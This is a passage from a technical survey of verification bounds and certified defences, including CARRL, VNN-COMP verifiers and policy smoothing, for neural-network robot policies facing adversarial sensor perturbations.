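Suppose two channels have products εᵢAᵢ of 0.3 and 0.4. An ℓ∞ attacker can push both channels to their limits and lower the bound by 0.7. An ℓ2 attacker can lower it by √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5. An ℓ1 attacker does best by changing only the channel with the larger product, which lowers the bound by 0.4. The pedestrian example has one channel, so the formula gives 0.6 − 0.3 · 4/3 = 0.2, as before.

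For ℓ1 and ℓ2 sets, the bounds have a little more looseness because Everett and colleagues use the box surrounding the set to classify units as active, inactive or undecided. They may therefore treat some units as undecided even though the attacker could not switch them.

Weng and colleagues point out that, to compare two outputs, one should bound their difference directly. In the example, Fast-Lin gives a lower bound of −0.32 on the value of going on minus the value of turning, and this bound is exact. Subtracting the separate bounds gives a looser 0.2 − 0.58 = −0.38, because the two bounds come from different distances. Since the difference can be negative, the ordinary policy's decision to go on is not verified as robust.

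### Tighter bounds and their cost

Any line αz with a slope α between 0 and 1 lies on or below the ReLU's graph, so it can replace Fast-Lin's lower line. CROWN, a later method, uses slope 1 if u is larger than −l and slope 0 otherwise, which leaves less space between the lines. Its successor α-CROWN adjusts the slopes step by step to make the final bound as tight as possible.

The full *linear program* requires each undecided unit to satisfy h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z and to stay on or below the upper line. Together these constraints confine (z, h) to a triangle. A standard solver finds the worst combination of values they allow. Exact solvers use the ReLU itself instead of the triangle. The table gives each method's range for Q(go) under two attack limits.

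| Method | Limit 0.3 m | Limit 0.6 m |
|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | −0.20 to 1.40 | −0.90 to 2.00 |
| Fast-Lin | 0.20 to 1.13 | −0.38 to 1.59 |
| CROWN | 0.20 to 1.00 | −0.40 to 1.30 |
| α-CROWN | 0.20 to 1.00 | −0.26 to 1.30 |
| Linear program | 0.20 to 1.00 | −0.26 to 1.30 |
| Exact | 0.20 to 1.00 | −0.20 to 1.30 |

The linear program's bounds are never looser than Fast-Lin's. CROWN's are usually tighter too, but this isn't guaranteed because CROWN sets each slope without regard to the final output. At the larger limit, its lower bound is slightly looser than Fast-Lin's. α-CROWN reduces the slope for h₂ from 1 to 0.29 and matches the linear program.

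Even the linear program is not exact, because it relaxes each unit separately. For example, if two units both compute ReLU(x) for the same x between −1 and 1, their outputs are always equal. But at x = 0 the triangle allows each output to be anything from 0 to 0.5, so the linear program cannot rule out a difference of 0.5.

Weng and colleagues measured how much this matters on small networks that recognise handwritten digits, with two layers of 20 units. They computed the largest change per pixel for which each method could guarantee that the network would not choose a given wrong label, and averaged the results over 100 images. The average was 0.0309 for Fast-Lin, 0.0319 for the linear program and 0.0777 for the exact answer. Most of the gap from the exact answer therefore came from treating units separately, and solving the linear program reduced it only slightly.

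On a network with two layers of 1,024 units, Fast-Lin took 0.16 seconds per image. A simplified linear program took 20.8 seconds and gave a bound about 10% tighter. The faster method is the obvious choice for a robot that must act several times a second. *GUARDIAN* (Rober, Rose and How, 2026) uses CROWN this way, on a network that estimates an aircraft's position on a runway from an image of 8 × 16 pixels. Computing the bounds and checking the command for safety took 0.032 seconds per step on a desktop processor.

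### Why bounds loosen with the attack limit and with depth

The two Fast-Lin lines for an undecided unit are −lu/(u − l) apart. In the example this gap is 0.13, which is exactly the error in the upper bound. If the interval from l to u doubles, so does the gap, and a larger attack limit also makes more units undecided. Fast-Lin's range for going on is exact up to a limit of 0.1 metres, 17% too wide at 0.3 metres and 32% too wide at 0.6 metres. So the certified value falls faster than the true worst case as the engineer allows for stronger attacks.

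Depth has a similar effect. Loose bounds in one layer widen the intervals in the next, which leaves more units undecided and moves their bounding lines further apart. When Weng and colleagues went from two layers of 20 units to three, the ratio of the exact limit to the one Fast-Lin could certify rose from 2.5 to 3.0. With layers of 1,024 units, the certified limit fell from 0.031 to 0.022, although the best attack needed a slightly larger change on the deeper network. A lower certified limit is therefore weak evidence that a network is more vulnerable.

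### Why exact answers are hard

An exact solver can remove the looseness by considering each case separately. If h₁ is inactive, d is at most 0.9 and Q(go) equals 2d − 1.2, which ranges from 0.2 to 0.6. If h₁ is active, Q(go) equals d − 0.3 and ranges from 0.6 to 1.0. The exact range is therefore 0.2 to 1.0. But a network with k undecided units has up to 2ᵏ cases, and k can be in the thousands. *Branch and bound* avoids most of them by computing fast bounds for each case and splitting the case further only if those bounds are inconclusive.

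No known method avoids exponential growth on every network, and there probably is none, because the problem is NP-complete. One can see why by encoding a logic puzzle as a network. The puzzle, called 3-SAT, asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃". If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the unit

ReLU(x₂ − x₁ − x₃)

outputs 1 when this condition is violated and 0 when it holds. The network's inputs can also take values between 0 and 1, so each variable gets two more units that compute ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1), which is zero only at 0 and 1. The puzzle has a solution exactly when some input makes all these terms zero. A verifier that could quickly settle this for every network would also solve 3-SAT quickly, and with it thousands of other problems for which nobody has found a fast method.

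Approximating the limit is also hard in the worst case. For ℓ1 attacks, Weng and colleagues prove that unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a certified limit within a factor of about ln n of the true one, where n is the number of units. For 10,000 units, that factor is about 9. Fast bounds are often much closer than this in practice.

### What current verifiers can handle

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) report the two latest rounds of an annual contest between verification programs. Within a time limit, each program must either prove that a property holds for every input in a given set or find a counterexample. α,β-CROWN, which combines α-CROWN with branch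 and bound on a graphics processor (GPU), won both rounds.

In the 2026 main track, α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, which its developers wrote in two months with the AI tool Claude Code, settled 3,108. A deliberately simple entry that used an attack, CROWN and α-CROWN but no splitting produced 544 proofs, though it also had no GPU.

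| Problem set | Parameters | Inputs | Average time limit | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for control tasks | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | 90 s | 12 of 12 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 116 s | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 100 s | 123 of 200 |
| Indoor images, moving camera | 0.5–7.4 million | 5,376 | 3.5 min | 99 of 100 |
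| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 s | 177 of 200 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 20 min | 18 of 18 |

Exact verification helps robots most when the control network is small. Weng and colleagues noted in 2018 that the solver Reluplex could take hours to answer a single query on a network of the ACAS Xu type, and α,β-CROWN now often takes about two seconds. The safety certificates in the first row had to satisfy forward invariance over an entire bounded state space, and the leading programs could either prove this or find a state where it failed. Such proofs can be done once, before deployment.

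For networks that take images, parameter count is a poor guide to how hard a problem is. VGG16 is by far the largest network in the table, but some of its problems let the attacker change only one pixel. The transformers are tiny, but they contain operations that are harder to bound than a ReLU. Another program, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. The α,β-CROWN team, which designed the transformer set, cautions that it may not expose unsound verifiers because the team filtered out most images on which an attack succeeded.

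A success rate can also be high because the attacker is allowed to do very little. In the moving-camera set, the camera typically shifts by a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by a 4,000th of a degree, far less than a moving robot vibrates. And even the largest network in the contest has only about a fiftieth of OpenVLA's roughly 7 billion parameters.

### How rounding can break a proof

The proofs behind these bounds assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, (10⁸ + 1) − 10⁸ gives 0, while (10⁸ − 10⁸) + 1 gives 1. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) explains that the result of a calculation therefore depends on the number format and the order of operations. Both may differ between the verifier's computer and the robot's, so the proof may apply to a slightly different function from the one that controls the robot.

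In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) showed that an attacker can exploit floating-point error. They efficiently found inputs to an already trained network that violated a complete verifier's robustness claims. They also constructed networks for which an incomplete verifier gave wrong results.

Rounding also made the competition hard to judge. Earlier rounds accepted counterexamples that violated the constraints by a small amount, so a proof and a counterexample for the same problem could both count as correct. In 2026 the input had to satisfy its constraints exactly, and the organisers recomputed the output with fixed software. If the output missed its constraints by no more than 0.0001, the program still earned points, but its answer could not refute another program's proof. Under these rules α,β-CROWN gave one incorrect answer,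 on a set with deliberately hidden counterexamples, and the fourth-placed NeuralSAT gave 94. These counts include invalid counterexamples, so not every incorrect answer was a false proof.

A verifier can stay sound by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up, and by allowing for the robot's own rounding, but this makes it slower. PyRAT, which came third, maintains floating-point soundness on ordinary processors but relies on GPUs for large networks. A precaution that takes less computation is to subtract a small margin from each certified value. In a small network with moderate weights, rounding typically changes a Q-value by about a millionth, so a margin of 0.001 would far exceed the typical error while barely lowering the certified values. The margin restores the guarantee only if someone has bounded the rounding error for that particular network, and Jia and Rinard's constructed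 examples are a reason not to assume that the error is small.

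## Choosing the action with the best guaranteed value

In the two-action example, the ordinary policy goes on, because the network's Q-value is 0.70 for going on and 0.55 for turning. But if the pedestrian is 0.7 metres away instead of the reported 1.0, going on is worth only 0.20. CARRL, the algorithm that Lütjens and colleagues introduced, allows for such errors by using the bounds on the Q-values to choose an action.

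### The max-min rule

CARRL builds on a rule from robust optimisation. For each action, find its lowest Q-value over all the states that the true one might be, then take the action whose lowest value is highest:

chosen action = argmax over a of [ min over s in B(ŝ) of Q(s, a) ]

Here B(ŝ) contains every true state from which the attacker could have produced the observation ŝ. Everett and colleagues call the resulting action *robust-optimal*. In the example, turning has a value of at least 0.52 and continuing has a value of at least 0.20, so the robot turns.

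Finding the exact minimum takes too long for most networks, so CARRL uses Fast-Lin's lower bound L(a) instead and takes the action with the highest L(a). In the example, the lower bounds are exact, so CARRL also turns. With an attack limit of zero, CARRL takes the same action as the ordinary policy.

An engineer adds the method to an already trained network and needs only the network's weights and an assumed attack limit. The proofs require this limit to be large enough that B(ŝ) contains the true state.

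Some attacks leave so few possible true inputs that the robot can check each one instead of computing bounds. In the version of Pong that Everett and colleagues tested, the attacker moves the ball down by a whole number of pixels. If the limit is seven pixels, there are eight possible true images, so the player runs the network on all eight and applies the max-min rule exactly.

A simpler defence against a false pedestrian position is to treat the pedestrian as large enough to cover every place they might be. Everett and colleagues compared this with CARRL in two situations. Enlarging the pedestrian gave each action a lower value than CARRL's bound did, so it was more conservative. It also works only for obstacles, whereas the max-min rule applies to any sensor reading.

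### What the rule guarantees

The max-min rule never chooses an action that could be worth q or less at some possible state if another action is worth more than q at every possible state, because the second action has the higher worst case. In the example, with q = 0.3, going on could be worth as little as 0.20, while turning is worth at least 0.52, so the rule rejects going on. If every action has a worst case of q or less, this guarantee does not apply.

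This claim is about exact minima. For it to hold for CARRL too, the computed lower bound of the better action must be above q. The action CARRL chooses then has a lower bound at least as high, so its true worst case is also above q.

CARRL chooses the robust-optimal action if its bounds rank the actions correctly. Everett and colleagues prove this for bounds that are a strictly increasing function of the exact worst case, such as bounds that are all too low by the same amount. Exact bounds also meet this condition. Fast-Lin's bounds are exact when it finds no undecided units, because the network is then linear over the whole set. They can also be exact when some units are undecided, as in the example, which has one undecided unit.

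CARRL can choose a worse action when its bounds rank the actions incorrectly. Suppose two actions have exact worst-case values of 0.50 and 0.40, but their computed lower bounds are 0.20 and 0.35. CARRL chooses the second action because its bound is higher, and loses 0.10 in worst-case value. This loss is at most the error in the bound for the action with the best exact worst-case value, which here is 0.50 − 0.20 = 0.30.

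CARRL also bounds how much less the chosen action a can be worth than the best action at the true state. This bound, called the certificate of solution quality, is the largest upper bound U of any action minus L(a). It holds because, at the true state, the best action is worth at most the largest upper bound and the chosen action is worth at least L(a).

The proof holds however the robot chose its action, so one can also compute a certificate for the ordinary policy. The certificate for going on is 1.13 − 0.20 = 0.93. The largest upper bound is the same for every action, so CARRL's choice always has the smallest certificate.

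### Why the certificate exceeds the real loss

For turning, the certificate is 1.13 − 0.52 = 0.61, which is more than the robot can actually lose. Part of the excess comes from Fast-Lin, whose upper bound on the value of going on is 1.13, while the true maximum is 1.00. With exact bounds, the certificate would be 0.48.

Even that is too high, because it combines two different distances. Going on is worth 1.00 only if the pedestrian is 1.3 metres away, and turning is worth 0.52 only if the pedestrian is 0.7 metres away. At 1.3 metres turning is worth 0.58, so the largest loss at any single distance is 0.42. Bounding the difference between the two Q-values directly removes this part of the excess.

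| Bounding method | Separate bounds for each action | Direct bound on the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-Lin | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| CROWN | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| Exact | 0.48 | 0.42 |

Everett and colleagues use Fast-Lin with separate bounds, the loosest combination in the table, and say that switching to CROWN would be a minor change. Direct bounds would require one more calculation for each alternative action.

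The remaining 0.42 comes from not knowing where the pedestrian is, and more computing cannot reduce it. Going on loses at most 0.32, which is less than turning can lose. This loss occurs at 0.7 metres, where going on is worth 0.20 and turning 0.52. A robot that minimised its largest loss would therefore go on. The max-min rule instead protects against low values, which is usually what a safety engineer wants. Going on loses most when the pedestrian is close, whereas turning loses most when the pedestrian is far away and the turn was unnecessary.

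### Penalising uncertainty, and policies without Q-values

Everett and colleagues also propose a rule for robots that should behave predictably. It subtracts a penalty for the width of each action's range and takes the action with the highest score:

score(a) = L(a) − λ [ U(a) − L(a) ]

With λ = 0, this is CARRL's usual rule. As λ grows, performance matters less, and in the limit the robot takes whichever action is least sensitive to the observation.

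The penalty can make the robot choose an action that is worse at every distance the pedestrian could be. If the robot in the example could also stop, and stopping were worth 0.50 at every distance, turning would still be the better action at each possible distance. But turning scores 0.52 − 0.06λ, so the robot would stop whenever λ was above one third.

Many training methods produce a network that outputs a score for each action, called a *logit*, instead of a Q-value. Everett and colleagues extend the rule to these networks by taking the action whose logit has the highest lower bound. If the policy is meant to be random, they convert the lower bounds into probabilities with a formula called softmax and draw the action from those. They tested the rule only on Q-networks, not on networks that output logits.

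Logits are a weaker basis for the rule than Q-values. Adding the same number to every logit at one state leaves the policy unchanged, but it can change which action has the highest worst-case logit over several states. Logits are also not in units of reward, so the gap between two logit bounds does not give a limit on how much reward the robot loses.

### Computing time and tighter bounds

In the pedestrian simulation, the Q-network has two layers of 64 units. Everett and colleagues measured an average of 1.85 milliseconds per decision with bounds and 0.30 without, on one desktop processor. The robot moves at 1 metre per second, so it covers less than 2 millimetres while CARRL computes a decision. For cartpole, where a cart balances a pole, the times were 0.68 and 0.24 milliseconds. An earlier version by Lütjens and colleagues took about 20 milliseconds in the pedestrian simulation because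 it handled the eleven headings one at a time.

Slower methods give tighter bounds, but they rarely changed the chosen action in this simulation. Everett and colleagues compared CARRL with the full linear program over 60 episodes. For attack limits below 0.1 metres, both chose the same action more than 99% of the time. Their choices differed more often at larger limits. CARRL did slightly better when the assumed limit was too small and slightly worse when it was too large, because its looser bounds make it more cautious.

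Because the linear program is itself a relaxation, a method that agrees with it in this comparison may still disagree with the exact max-min rule. Even when two methods choose the same action, they can give it different certificates, because the certificate also depends on the upper bounds.

The bounds become loose for large sets. In one situation, Everett and colleagues densely sampled the other agent's possible positions and found a lowest Q-value of 0.30 for the rightmost heading. CARRL's bound was 0.16, a difference of more than half the penalty for a collision.

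### Errors in the learned Q-values

All these guarantees concern the network's predictions. Everett and colleagues suggest a correction for errors in these predictions. If every prediction is within α of the true Q-value, subtracting α from each lower bound and adding it to each upper bound makes the bounds valid for the true values. This increases the certificate by 2α, so if α were 0.1, the certificate for turning would rise from 0.61 to 0.81.

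The correction lowers every bound by the same amount, so it does not change the robot's behaviour. It could change the behaviour only if the engineer knew that the predictions were less accurate for some actions than for others. The larger problem is that nobody knows α for a typical trained network. Test episodes can reveal errors but cannot rule out a larger one elsewhere in the set.

A larger perturbation set makes such errors more likely to affect the choice of action. When Lütjens and colleagues assumed an attack limit much above 0.1 metres, the robot ran away from the obstacle and never reached its goal. They suspect that the set then included states far from the training data, where the Q-values were inaccurate. Because each action is scored by its lowest Q-value over the set, a single state where the network wrongly predicts a very low value is enough to rule out a good action. But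 they note that even a robot with perfect Q-values could stop or run away if every action might lead to a collision. Roboticists call this the *freezing robot problem*.

### From one step to a whole episode

Even with perfect Q-values, a certificate covers only one decision. An action's Q-value is the return if the robot takes the best action at every later step. A robot under a lasting attack will not do that. Neither will a CARRL robot that is not under attack, because it keeps choosing cautious actions. The certificate for one step therefore does not bound the return or the number of collisions.

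If the Q-values are correct, each certificate limits how much of the best achievable return the robot gives up at that step. It follows from a standard argument in reinforcement learning that the total loss of average return is at most the average sum of the discounted certificates over the episode. This bound holds however long the attack lasts, because the attacker affects the return only through the robot's actions.

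The sum of the certificates is rarely informative. Certificates of 0.61 at each of 100 steps add up to 61 without discounting, but the return in the pedestrian simulation can vary only between −0.25 and 1, a range of 1.25. The certificates would have to average less than 0.0125 for their sum to rule out any loss within that range. A single certificate above 1.25 is uninformative by itself, and even one of 0.61 allows a loss equivalent to 49 collisions in every 100 episodes that would otherwise have reached the goal.

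Small losses add up in practice. *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng, 2026) tested the max-min rule on a 5 × 5 grid where each step subtracts 1 point, a gold cell adds 10 and a bomb cell subtracts 10. The attacker can report a neighbouring cell instead of the true one. With no attack, an agent using a Q-function learned with the usual update averaged 7.45 points under the ordinary rule and −732 under the max-min rule. In 73.5% of the episodes, the max-min agent was still wandering when the run hit its 1,000-step limit. Each wasted move lost only a point or two, so nearly every decision looked acceptable by itself.

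Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, raise a related objection to methods that certify each choice with lower bounds on ordinary Q-values, as CARRL does. They argue that an action can look safe now but lead to a state where the next attack is devastating. In their example, two routes home are equally good without an attack, but one passes close to a bomb, where a small error is enough to cause disaster. Q-values learned from clean observations do not reflect this danger. Everett and colleagues leave protection against attackers who plan several steps ahead as an open question.

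*Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026) reviews CARRL alongside methods that directly bound the return of an episode. Another approach is to compute Q-values that account for later attacks.

### Q-values that allow for later attacks

For a fixed policy π, Liang and colleagues define a Q-value that assumes the worst attack at every later step. It is the counterpart for Q-values of Zhang and colleagues' equation for the best attack:

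Q(s, a) = E[ R(s, a) + γ · min over a′ in A(s′) of Q(s′, a′) ]

where s′ is the next true state and A(s′) contains every action that the attacker can make the policy take there. The ordinary Q-value uses the best next action instead of the worst one in A(s′). Applying the equation repeatedly again converges to the right values. Liang and colleagues find A(s′) by bounding the policy network's output. Loose bounds can only enlarge A(s′) and so lower the result, which means that an exact solution would still be a sound lower bound.

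In practice, Liang and colleagues train a second network to approximate the solution, so its output is an estimate and is again subject to learning errors. The estimate also applies only to one particular policy, because using it to choose different actions would change the set A(s′). They use it mainly to guide training. *TCRL* (2026) defines a similar worst-case value for safety costs, for attacks linked from one time step to the next.

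*Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (Sun and Zheng, 2024) instead builds the max-min rule into training, so that training and deployment use the same rule. Each Q-value update uses the value of the action that the max-min rule would take at the next state under attack. But the policy changes with every update, so the Q-values may never converge.

They nevertheless bound the eventual gap between the resulting values and the best ones without attack:

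gap ≤ (1 + γ)/(1 − γ)² · Δ, with Δ = 2εγ [ l_r + l_p · |S| · R_max/(1 − γ) ]

l_r and l_p measure how quickly rewards and transition probabilities change between neighbouring states, |S| is the number of states and R_max is the largest reward. The factor 2ε arises because the true state and the state the robot prepares for can be on opposite sides of the observation, each up to ε away. In the example, the pedestrian may be 1.3 metres away while the robot prepares for 0.7 metres, a difference of 0.6 metres, which is twice the attack limit.

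The theorem shows what makes caution greatly reduce performance, but its bound is of little practical use because it is very weak, as is Zhang and colleagues' bound on the loss under attack. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the theorem's bound is informative only if Δ is below about 0.005. A large number of states can be enough to raise Δ above that.

### Ruling out states with earlier observations

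CARRL considers every state consistent with the current observation, including some that earlier observations have ruled out. Sun and Zheng's method keeps a set of states that the robot could be in. After each action, it computes which states could follow from those in the set and discards any that the new observation rules out.

Suppose neither the robot nor the pedestrian moves between two readings. A reported distance of 1.0 metre means the true distance is between 0.7 and 1.3 metres, and a second report of 1.2 metres means it is between 0.9 and 1.5. Together, the reports narrow the range to 0.9 to 1.3 metres. Over this range, going on is worth at least 0.60 and turning at least 0.54, so under the max-min rule the robot now goes on. An attacker can keep the range from narrowing by sending the same report twice.

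Sun and Zheng found that the max-min rule alone scored −71 points in a continuous grid world with a large attack limit, no better than the −53 of an ordinary network. Combined with the narrowed set, the rule scored 176. These scores are averages over only ten episodes, and the version without memory took its minimum over random samples.

Venkatesh and colleagues obtained a similar result on another continuous grid. Against an attack designed for each rule, the ordinary policy scored −20.8, the max-min rule without memory scored −26.0, and the version with a narrowed set scored 2.0. The network trained without memory performed poorly even without an attack, which probably accounts for part of the difference. Both results still suggest that CARRL's set may be too large to be useful when nearby states require different actions.

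Narrowing requires a model of which states can follow which. For large problems, Sun and Zheng train a network to guess the possible states, so the set may omit the true state. Venkatesh and colleagues avoid this problem by computing a box of possible states from known equations of motion. An attacker can also exploit the set. On the 5 × 5 grid, attackers who knew which cells the agent considered possible lowered the average return of pessimistically trained agents from −159 to −435.

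The tests by Venkatesh and colleagues support CARRL on a different point, that a robot can benefit from the max-min rule without special training. On the 5 × 5 grid, they recorded each agent's worst result across 21 trained attackers and no attack. For Q-functions learned with the usual update, changing only the decision rule improved this result in 76.4% of 500 runs, though the average rose modestly, from −950 to −848. On cartpole, they added the rule to ordinary networks without retraining them. Under the worst of nine constant shifts to the pole's readings, the average score rose from 179 to 429 out of 500.

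These scores are not certified, because on continuous problems Venkatesh and colleagues take the minimum over a few sample points, which can miss the worst state. But CARRL's bounding methods can be applied to the narrowed box. When Venkatesh and colleagues replaced the sample points with an interval bound on cartpole, the robot still scored 500 under random noise and under a random search for harmful observations.

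### Continuous actions

CARRL computes one bound per action, so it needs a short list of actions. It can choose among eleven headings, but it is unsuited to an arm with seven joints, where ten commands per joint would give ten million combinations. Lütjens and colleagues left continuous actions to future work, and Everett and colleagues still listed them as an open question.

The method of Liang and colleagues works with continuous actions. It computes a range that contains every command the attacked policy could output, then uses gradient descent to search that range for the command with the lowest estimated value. The search may miss the lowest value, so this step gives no guarantee. *Robust off-policy Reinforcement Learning via Soft Constrained Adversary* (2024) notes that nobody had shown that the method works for continuous actions with off-policy algorithms, which learn from stored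 experience that earlier policies collected.

In principle, CARRL's approach carries over if the network takes both the state and the action as inputs. The robot could try a few hundred candidate commands and compute a lower bound for each. It might miss the best command, but the bound for the one it chose would still be sound. The certificate would also require an upper bound over all states and commands at once, which is likely to be loose because it must cover a much larger set of inputs.

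## Guaranteeing the result of a whole episode

An operator usually wants to know how likely the robot is to finish its task under attack, but each of CARRL's certificates covers only one decision, and adding them up over an episode is rarely informative. Proofs that no attack can change an action give no bound on the episode's return if even one step lacks such a proof.

In Pong, such proofs tend to fail at moments that hardly matter. Wu and colleagues found that the proofs covered large perturbations when the ball was approaching the player's paddle, but only small ones when it was moving towards the opponent or had left the screen.

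*Randomized smoothing* can bound the result of the episode without a proof for every step. The robot adds random noise to each observation before the policy receives it, and the engineer measures how often the robot succeeds with this noise and no attack. The noise partly hides any small shift by the attacker, which limits how far an attack can reduce the success rate. The method doesn't use the network's internal details, so it works for any architecture and for continuous commands.

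### From a success rate to a guarantee

Kumar and colleagues' version, *policy smoothing*, adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every channel of each observation. The attacker has one ℓ2 budget B for the whole episode and can divide it among the steps in any way. Sensor channels in different units have to be rescaled first, because B and σ apply to all of them together.

Suppose the noisy robot completes 9,540 of 10,000 episodes without an attack. A standard confidence bound then gives a success probability p of at least 0.95, with 95% confidence. For every attack within the budget, Kumar and colleagues prove

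success probability under attack ≥ Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ )

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For p = 0.95, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.645. If σ is 0.2, a budget of 0.2 lowers this to 0.645, which gives Φ(0.645) = 0.74. A budget of 0.4 lowers it to −0.355, which gives Φ(−0.355) = 0.36.

"Success" can be any yes-or-no property of an episode, such as avoiding a collision, so the guarantee is more useful for safety than a bound on the return. However, it weakens quickly for rare accidents. If the noisy robot collides in at most 1% of episodes without an attack, the formula only limits collisions to 9% of episodes at a budget of 0.2 and 37% at 0.4.

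When a task has many possible scores, Kumar and colleagues apply the formula to the probability of exceeding each score and combine the results into a bound on the average score. With 10,000 episodes and 95% confidence, the allowance for sampling error is 1.4 percentage points at every score.

### An attacker who learns during the episode

The formula was already known for image classifiers. Adding noise to the clean image and to the attacked image produces two round Gaussian clouds of the same size, with centres at most B apart. The more the clouds overlap, the less the classifier's behaviour can differ between them.

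This argument fails for a robot because its actions can reveal something about the noise it has added. The attacker can use this information to choose the next shift, which then depends on earlier noise. As a result, the noisy observations from a whole attacked episode no longer form a round cloud.

Kumar and colleagues prove a new lemma to show that the formula still holds. They first show that an attacker gains nothing by choosing at random, since at least one of the choices must be as bad for the robot as the average. They then fix everything up to some late step. The remaining noise again forms a round cloud, so only the total length of the remaining shift matters. They can therefore replace an attack that spreads its remaining budget over two steps with one that uses it all at the earlier step, without raising the guaranteed probability. Repeating this replacement leaves an attack that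 shifts one number in the first observation by B. The formula compares the two resulting bell curves.

A real attacker may do better to strike after the first step, because the replacement covers the worst combination of task and policy, which may be very different from the robot's own. Kumar and colleagues construct such a combination, a one-step task in which the policy takes the rewarded action only if a single reading is below a threshold. The formula is exact in that case, so improving it requires more information about the task or the policy.

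The proof assumes the attacker may know all past noise, but not the noise the robot is about to add. If the attacker could predict the robot's random numbers, they could choose each shift to suit the noise, and the guarantee would no longer hold.

### Why the guarantee fades on long tasks

A shift of 0.02 at each of 200 steps uses a budget of 0.02 · √200 = 0.28, so the guaranteed success rate is 0.59. In the table, only the length of the task changes, while the shift per step stays at 0.02, σ at 0.2 and p at 0.95.

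| Steps | Budget used | Guaranteed success |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.14 | 0.83 |
| 200 | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| 800 | 0.57 | 0.12 |
| 2,000 | 0.89 | 0.002 |

At ten decisions a second, 200 steps take 20 seconds and 2,000 take a little over three minutes. To keep the guarantee of 0.59 for 800 steps, the robot would have to succeed as often with twice as much noise.

Better performance without an attack strengthens the guarantee only up to a point. Even if all 10,000 episodes succeed, the confidence bound on p is 0.9997, and the guarantee falls below one half once the budget exceeds 3.43σ. In the example, that happens after about 1,180 steps. A million successful episodes without a failure would raise that limit only to 4.53σ.

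The limitation is worse for images. Changing every pixel of an 84 × 84 image by 1/255 of the brightness range is a shift of length 0.33, and doing so for 100 frames uses a budget of 3.3. Guaranteeing success in even half of the episodes would require noise with a standard deviation of about 0.96, nearly the whole brightness range. Policy smoothing is therefore suited to an attacker who can act only briefly, but is a poor match for one who can change every frame a little.

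Kumar and colleagues tested the method on Cartpole, Mountain Car, the game Freeway and a short, one-goal version of Pong that typically lasts about 100 steps. They computed the bounds from 10,000 episodes with 95% confidence. In Cartpole and Pong, the smoothed policy's certified average was higher than the average an undefended policy actually achieved under attack, so the guarantee can be worth having, at least on short tasks.

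The bound was useless on the full Pong game, which ends when one side has 21 goals. The formula allows for tasks where one early shift ruins everything that follows, but each round of Pong starts almost afresh. A longer game gives the attacker more opportunities, and the budget needed to affect the average round grows with the square root of the number of rounds, while the noise the policy can tolerate does not grow.

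An engineer can avoid part of this loss if the task starts afresh at intervals. Suppose a robot makes ten deliveries of 200 steps each and returns to the same starting conditions after each one. With a shift of 0.02 at every step, each delivery succeeds with probability at least 0.59, whatever happened before, so the robot completes at least 5.9 of the ten on average. An engineer who treated the same work as one episode of 2,000 steps, in which all ten deliveries must succeed, could guarantee almost nothing. The per-delivery guarantee holds only if no effect of an earlier attack, such as a corrupted map, survives the reset.

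### Radii and percentiles in CROP

CROP, the framework by Wu and colleagues, uses a separate attack limit ε for each step. To certify a single action, it averages the network's Q-values over many noisy copies of the observation and takes the action with the highest average. The size of perturbation that provably cannot change this action, called the *certified radius*, is

r = σ/2 · [ Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂) ]

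where q₁ and q₂ are the averages for the best and second-best actions, rescaled so that the lowest possible Q-value is 0 and the highest is 1. With averages of 0.70 and 0.55 and σ = 0.2, the radius is 0.040. Allowing for sampling error with 10,000 copies reduces it to 0.033. With only 100 copies, the allowance is larger than the gap between the two actions and there is no certificate.

The radius also depends on the assumed range of Q-values. If they could reach 10 instead of 1, the same two averages would be too close together to certify even with 10,000 copies. Wu and colleagues estimate the range from sample episodes and clip any value outside it, which keeps the certificate sound. *Breaking the Barrier* (Sun, Gao and Weng, 2024) argues that this estimate can make the radius imprecise. It instead uses the fraction of noisy copies in which each action ranks best, which is always between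 0 and 1.

More noise increases the factor σ but usually narrows the gap between the averages, so the best setting depends on the task and the policy. In Freeway, networks trained with Zhang and colleagues' method reached certified radii above 2.0 at σ = 4, while the one trained with Oikarinen and colleagues' method peaked at about 1.6, at σ = 1. For Pong, Wu and colleagues recommend a σ of only 0.01 to 0.03. These figures are for pixel values between 0 and 1.

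Averaging 10,000 noisy copies is far too slow for most robots. Wu and colleagues report that this takes 2 to 9 seconds on a graphics processor, and their policy needs the average before every action. Policy smoothing uses one noisy copy per step, so it adds almost no computing time during operation.

For the return of an episode, CROP has a faster method that also uses one noisy copy per step. It gives a bound on the average return and one on any chosen percentile. The bound on the average subtracts

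(J_max − J_min) · √(2/π) · ε√H/σ

from the average return without an attack. H is the number of steps, and J_min and J_max are the lowest and highest possible returns. With ε = 0.02, H = 200 and σ = 0.2, this subtracts 1.13 times the whole range of returns, so the bound says nothing. Wu and colleagues themselves call it too loose for practical use.

The percentile bound is much better. It states that the p-th percentile of the return under attack is at least as high as the p′-th percentile without an attack, where

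p′ = Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ε√H/σ )

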